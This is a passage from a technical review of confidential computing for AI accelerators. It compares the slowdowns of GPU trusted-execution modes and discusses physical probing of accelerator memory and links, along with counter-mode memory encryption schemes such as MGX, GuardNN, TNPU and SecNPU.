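| H100, AMD | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | Various | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| H200, Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | 1 to 64 | 62.8% falling to 35.0% |
| B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
| B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 | Almost none |
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 32 | About 3% |
| B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 128 | 21%, or 9% after changing one setting |

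Computation accounts for almost none of the loss. On the B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of their normal speed, while transfers between the CPU and GPU ran at about a fifth of theirs.

Sending commands also takes longer. On the B200, each command to start work on the GPU took about 12 microseconds more in confidential mode. One test with vLLM used about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added

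185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay made each step about 50% longer. If a larger batch had made the step last 20 milliseconds, the same delay would have added about 11%. Recording a whole step and launching it with one command nearly eliminates the delay. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Yin and Wang give a different explanation. They traced almost all of the delay in their B300 test to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as usual. The studies used different software and models, so each explanation could be right for its own system. Both teams also found that confidential mode prevents a common optimization, in which the software copies out one step's results while preparing the next, because the software has to wait for the copy to finish.

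Software changes can recover much of this loss. Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap with the unprotected system by turning off the optimization. The modified SGLang moves the waiting to a separate thread, but its result doesn't directly measure the effect of that change because the table's two single-GPU B200 tests used different models.

Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. Direct copies between B200s ran about 11% to 18% slower, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. Training on eight of them took 11% to 24% longer, depending on the model and number format.

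### Why the overheads can't be ranked

Comparing GuardAIn's reported overhead of 0.028% with the H200's 35% or more is misleading because the tests used different workloads and hardware. GuardAIn processed about 2,000 tokens of input on an older, slower chip, while the H200 test used 128 tokens of input and 128 of output. A fixed delay of 2 milliseconds adds 1% to a step that takes 200 milliseconds and 50% to one that takes 4, so a slow chip can appear to have better protection. Yin and Wang saw this effect with NVIDIA's own products, where one workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, though with a newer version of vLLM.

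The percentages also don't count work that a design leaves out. GuardAIn's figure compares protected and unprotected runs that both handle one request at a time, so it excludes the loss of batching. It also excludes tokenizing on the customer's computer. ITX's figures are for training image classifiers, and Graviton's come from emulated hardware.

Even the NVIDIA results are hard to compare with one another. Chrapek and colleagues rented separate confidential and ordinary machines, while the B200 study switched protection on and off on a single server. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, so small differences in their results mean little.

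A useful benchmark would test every design with the same models, number format and recorded stream of requests from many users, each with their own key. The models would include one large, popular model and a group of small models with uneven demand. Each team would run its system on the same machine with protection on and off, using the best available software in both cases.

The results should include tokens per second, the wait for the first token and the cost per million tokens, as well as the percentage slowdown. They should count loading, attestation and any work on users' computers, and give separate times for computation, commands, CPU–GPU transfers and communication between accelerators.

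The most informative test would run both designs on the same chip. Researchers could run GuardAIn on an Ascend 910A, then put the driver for an identical chip in a confidential virtual machine and protect the connection with a bus controller like ccAI's. Any difference in performance would then reflect the choice of trusted component rather than chip speed.

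## Physical attacks on accelerator memory and links

An operator who opens a server can attach a probe to any wire outside a chip's package. In an accelerator-only design, probing the CPU's memory reveals little, because only encrypted data goes there. Whether the accelerator can withstand probing depends on where its memory is and which wires carry its data and keys.

### Memory inside the package

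Graviton and GuardAIn both leave decrypted data in memory that shares a package with the accelerator. In current AI chips this memory is usually HBM, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor on a shared slice of silicon. Designers commonly assume that HBM is too hard to probe. Wang and colleagues assume this too, and in their survey they rate the physical threat to unencrypted HBM as minimal.

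High-bandwidth memory (HBM) should be harder to tap than a server's ordinary memory modules, which sit in sockets, so an attacker can pull one out and insert an interposer. An HBM stack has no socket, and its thousand or so data lines run through silicon inside the package and are much finer than the tracks on a circuit board. An attacker would have to open the package, reach those lines without breaking them and keep the chip running.

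This is a good reason to expect the attack to be expensive, but such estimates can become outdated. TEE.fail and similar attacks tapped server memory for far less than researchers had estimated. The comparison is imperfect because those attacks relied on standard sockets and second-hand equipment, neither of which would help with HBM.

ITX relies on a safer assumption because the IPU's working memory is on the chip, so an attacker would have to read the internal wiring of a running processor to get the data.

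### Wires outside the package

Many accelerators have memory chips soldered to the circuit board around the processor, where an attacker can reach the connections without opening a package. Some GPUs sold for confidential computing are built this way, including NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000, which uses GDDR7 memory instead of HBM. The argument that packaging protects the memory connections doesn't apply to these GPUs.

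Wang and colleagues count 30 of the 51 designs they survey as exposed to physical attacks because those designs lack memory encryption. Their list contains only 28 different designs, since CAGE and Portal each appear twice. About half are for chips, such as those in phones, in which the accelerator shares memory with the CPU.

The count also doesn't account for other defenses. The list includes ccAI and the data-center design by Dhar and colleagues, although both seal their accelerators in a chassis that detects tampering. It also includes GuardNN because the design lacks encryption in the host's memory and on the bus, but a GuardNN user encrypts the data before the host receives it. The survey is better evidence that designers neglect memory encryption than that an attacker could break 30 systems.

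Links between accelerators are a second weak point, because the intermediate results they carry may reveal something about a prompt. Neither ITX nor GuardAIn has the hardware to encrypt these links, so for now both can protect a model from this operator only if the model fits on one chip.

The wiring between the CCU and the IPU in ITX is also exposed. The CCU sends data keys over this wiring, so users have to trust it with their keys as well as with the firmware measurements. ITX therefore has some of the best-protected working memory of the designs compared here, but a weak point in its key management, at least until its root of trust moves onto the IPU.

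### What NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt

NVIDIA's white paper is clear about links between GPUs but not about GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the two generations as follows:

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted when several GPUs serve one virtual machine |
| GPU memory | No clear statement | No clear statement |

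On Hopper, NVIDIA reduces the risk by giving all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. No other customer then shares the links between the GPUs, but someone could still probe the links.

The H100 probably stores data unencrypted and relies on its package and access controls to protect it. The white paper describes the GPU moving data into its protected memory and decrypting it there, and doesn't mention encrypting it again. The survey by Wang and colleagues also places the H100 among the designs without memory encryption. However, one sentence in the white paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean that the GPU encrypts its memory. There is less evidence about Blackwell.

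NVIDIA's threat model includes "basic" physical attacks and excludes "sophisticated" ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur count interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as basic and say that these should not be able to leak data. For DDR, this protection depends on the CPU's memory encryption, which TEE.fail defeated with an interposer. The CPU's memory is therefore probably the weakest in a confidential NVIDIA server, and an accelerator-only design doesn't have to trust it.

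### How memory encryption works

If designers can't rely on the package, the accelerator has to encrypt whatever it stores outside the chip. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022), in *MGX*, describe the usual method. The chip divides memory into blocks and gives each block a version number, which counts how often the chip has written to it. To write a block, the chip takes these steps:

1. It increases the version number.
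2. It encrypts the block's address and version number with AES. The result is a pad, a string of bits that looks random.
3. It combines the pad with the data using XOR, an operation that flips each bit of the data wherever the pad has a 1.
4. It computes a MAC from the encrypted data, the address and the version number, and stores it.

In symbols, with key *K* and ⊕ for XOR:

encrypted data = data ⊕ AES<sub>K</sub>(address, version number)

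To read the block, the chip computes the same pad and applies XOR again. It can prepare the pad while waiting for the data, so decryption adds little delay.

The version number also prevents the leak that TEE.fail exploited. The pad changes with every write, so the same data at the same address is encrypted differently each time. But the chip must never use a pad twice. If it did, an attacker could XOR the two encrypted blocks, which would cancel the pad and show how the original data differ.

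#### Why a MAC is not enough

A MAC reveals whether someone has changed a block or moved it to another address, but it doesn't stop a replay. Suppose a block is at version 6, and an attacker has saved its contents, MAC and version number from version 5. If all three are in external memory, the attacker can restore them together. They match one another, so the chip accepts the old data.

An integrity tree lets the chip detect when an attacker restores an old version number in memory. The chip hashes the version numbers in small groups, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one hash is left, called the root, which it keeps on the chip. The attacker can also restore all the old hashes in memory, but can't change the root, so the check fails.

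Checking data against the integrity tree takes time because the tree has many levels. With eight branches at each node, a tree over 16 GB of memory in 64-byte blocks needs ten. A CPU rarely has to check all of them, because it caches the nodes it has checked recently. Caching helps an AI chip less when it streams through gigabytes of weights, because it seldom returns to a node before the cache has replaced it.

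### Why 64-byte blocks suit a CPU

A CPU normally reads memory 64 bytes at a time. If each 64-byte block has an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte MAC, every read needs one version number and one MAC.

An AI chip might instead read a tile of 1 MB, a rectangular piece of a large matrix. With the same blocks, it has to check

1,048,576 ÷ 64 = 16,384 blocks,

and it has to fetch

16,384 × (8 + 8) = 262,144 bytes

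of version numbers and MACs. That is 25% more data, without counting the tree.

If the chip always reads and writes the whole tile, it needs only one version number for the tile and can keep that number on the chip. With one MAC for every 512 bytes, it fetches 2,048 MACs, or 16 KB, per tile, and the extra data falls to about 1.6% of the tile's size.

A CPU couldn't use such large units efficiently, because it would have to read the rest of the unit to compute a new MAC every time it changed a single value.

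The difference matters for language models because the chip reads nearly all the weights for each generation step, and memory speed often limits how fast the chip can generate text. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 16 GB of weights. Each step would fetch another 4 GB of version numbers and MACs with 64-byte blocks, but only about 0.25 GB with the larger units.

### Working out version numbers instead of storing them

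A neural network's memory writes usually happen in an order known in advance, which makes large units practical. MGX uses this to avoid storing version numbers in external memory. Instead, a trusted program on the accelerator's control processor computes them from its position in the schedule.

Suppose the chip multiplies matrices A and B, both written with version number *n*, and computes the result, C, in two rounds. In the first round it writes partial results with number *n* + 1. In the second it reads them back using *n* + 1, adds the remaining terms and writes the final results with *n* + 2. The program needs to store only one number for each matrix. Different parts of C can share a number because each part has its own address and therefore its own pad.

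MGX doesn't need an integrity tree because it keeps no version numbers in external memory, where an attacker could restore old ones. It also allows irregular reads, since only writes change a version number. A network with 127 layers needs about 1 KB of on-chip storage for its version numbers.

MGX still stores MACs in memory, usually one for every 512 bytes. Recommendation models look up small entries in large tables, so MGX keeps one MAC for every 64 bytes of those tables.

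#### Who keeps count

In MGX, a trusted CPU TEE prepares the data and supplies the accelerator's program, so memory encryption doesn't by itself remove the CPU from the TCB.

GuardNN removes the need to trust the host for confidentiality by handling version numbers differently for reads and writes. The chip keeps its own counters for writes, so a malicious host can't make it reuse an encryption pad. The host supplies the version numbers for reads, where a wrong number only makes the data decrypt to nonsense.

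GuardNN's integrity mode may still allow a replay attack. The host could restore an old memory block with its MAC and supply the old version number, so the MAC would match. But a user who checked the chip's signed record of the job should notice the wrong number.

*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) takes a third approach, for NPUs that share memory with a CPU. Software in a CPU enclave keeps one version number for each tensor, the array of values that a layer reads or writes. The version numbers are stored in a small region of memory protected by an ordinary integrity tree, and the rest of the memory needs no tree.

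TNPU includes the version number in its MACs but not in its encryption. It can therefore detect a replay, but its encryption has the same weakness that TEE.fail exploited in server CPUs.

| Design | Who supplies the version numbers | Is a trusted CPU needed? | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Program on the accelerator | Yes | 3.2% slower for inference and 4.7% for training than with no protection |
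| GuardNN with integrity checks | Accelerator for writes, untrusted host for reads | No | About 5% slower for inference and 7% for training than with no protection |
| TNPU | Software in a CPU enclave | Yes | 10.0% faster on a small NPU and 7.5% on a large one than with an integrity tree |

The GuardNN paper gives simulated overheads of 1.05% and 1.07%, but these appear to be ratios of protected to unprotected running time misprinted as percentages, because the paper elsewhere reports a 5% overhead for one of the same networks. The encryption-only FPGA prototype was at most 3.1% slower.

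In the MGX simulations, conventional protection with 64-byte blocks and a tree slowed neural networks by 28% on average. For inference, the overhead was 16% with large MAC units alone and 8% with computed version numbers alone, so MGX needs both to reach its low overhead.

#### Would the savings carry over to a large GPU?

The same research group produced MGX and GuardNN, and simulated both on a chip modeled on Google's first TPU with DDR4 memory. Hua and colleagues estimate that encrypting this memory's traffic at 34 GB per second would take 344 small AES engines, which would use about 1.3 watts. An H100's HBM moves about 3,350 GB per second, almost 100 times as much. If the power grew in proportion, encryption would use about 130 watts. Newer manufacturing processes would reduce this considerably, but encrypting HBM would still be more demanding than the simulations suggest.

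GPUs are also less predictable than NPUs. Wang and colleagues explain that GPU programs access memory in units of very different sizes, so a single large size doesn't suit them all. Designs for GPUs combine large units for data that rarely changes with small units for the rest.

More recent work tries to make the encryption hardware smaller. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that produces several pads from one AES engine by combining its output with keys that AES already generates internally. The design also computes MACs for blocks, tiles and whole layers, so the chip fetches fewer MACs from memory. In simulation, it ran 12.3% faster than earlier protected designs.

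The shortcut for producing pads needs careful review because AES's internal keys change only when the main key does. Unless the design varies them in some other way, an attacker who knew the contents of one block might work out how its pads were related and use that relationship against other blocks.

### When the CPU and accelerator encrypt differently

If the CPU protects its memory in 64-byte blocks and the accelerator uses larger units, data needs new version numbers and message authentication codes when it moves between them. Wang and colleagues simulated the resulting slowdown for language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters running on an NPU. Preparing and synchronizing the version numbers and codes added 48% to 73% to the time before the first token. Updating and checking them added 40% to 45% to the time spent generating the remaining tokens.

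These figures are for designs in which the CPU and NPU keep coordinating their protection throughout the job. An accelerator that manages its own memory protection, as GuardNN does, would avoid most of that coordination. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against splitting protection between two chips than against memory encryption.

In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce the overhead. Part of the overhead arises because the software rearranges a model's data for the NPU, which changes the addresses that the pads and MACs depend on. SecNPU adds a small table that links each new address to the original one, so the NPU can reuse the CPU's version numbers and MACs. It transfers them while the NPU processes the prompt and checks them later.

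In simulation, start-up was 1.61 times as fast with SecNPU as with a design that divides protection between the CPU and NPU. Overall inference was 1.22 times as fast as with that design, and 1.51 times as fast as when the CPU did all the checking. SecNPU shares five authors with the survey, so its results don't independently confirm the survey's figures.

Peng and colleagues call SecNPU "CPU-decoupled", but the term refers only to memory protection during the job. They still include the CPU in the TCB.

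### What probing a modern package would change

A published attack that read HBM in a working accelerator would affect designs with and without a trusted CPU. GuardAIn keeps decrypted models in HBM, and the H100 appears to do the same. Such an attack would be a reason to encrypt that memory, as GuardNN does, which for most accelerators would mean waiting for a new chip. Adding a CPU TEE wouldn't help, because it can't protect memory inside the accelerator's package.

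An attack that destroys the chip could still steal a model, because the thief needs only one copy of the weights. To read customers' prompts over several months, an attacker would have to keep the accelerator running normally with a probe in place.

Failed attempts would also be useful if researchers published their budget, equipment and how far they got. Model owners could then compare the likely cost of an attack with the value of their weights, instead of assuming the package is too hard to open.
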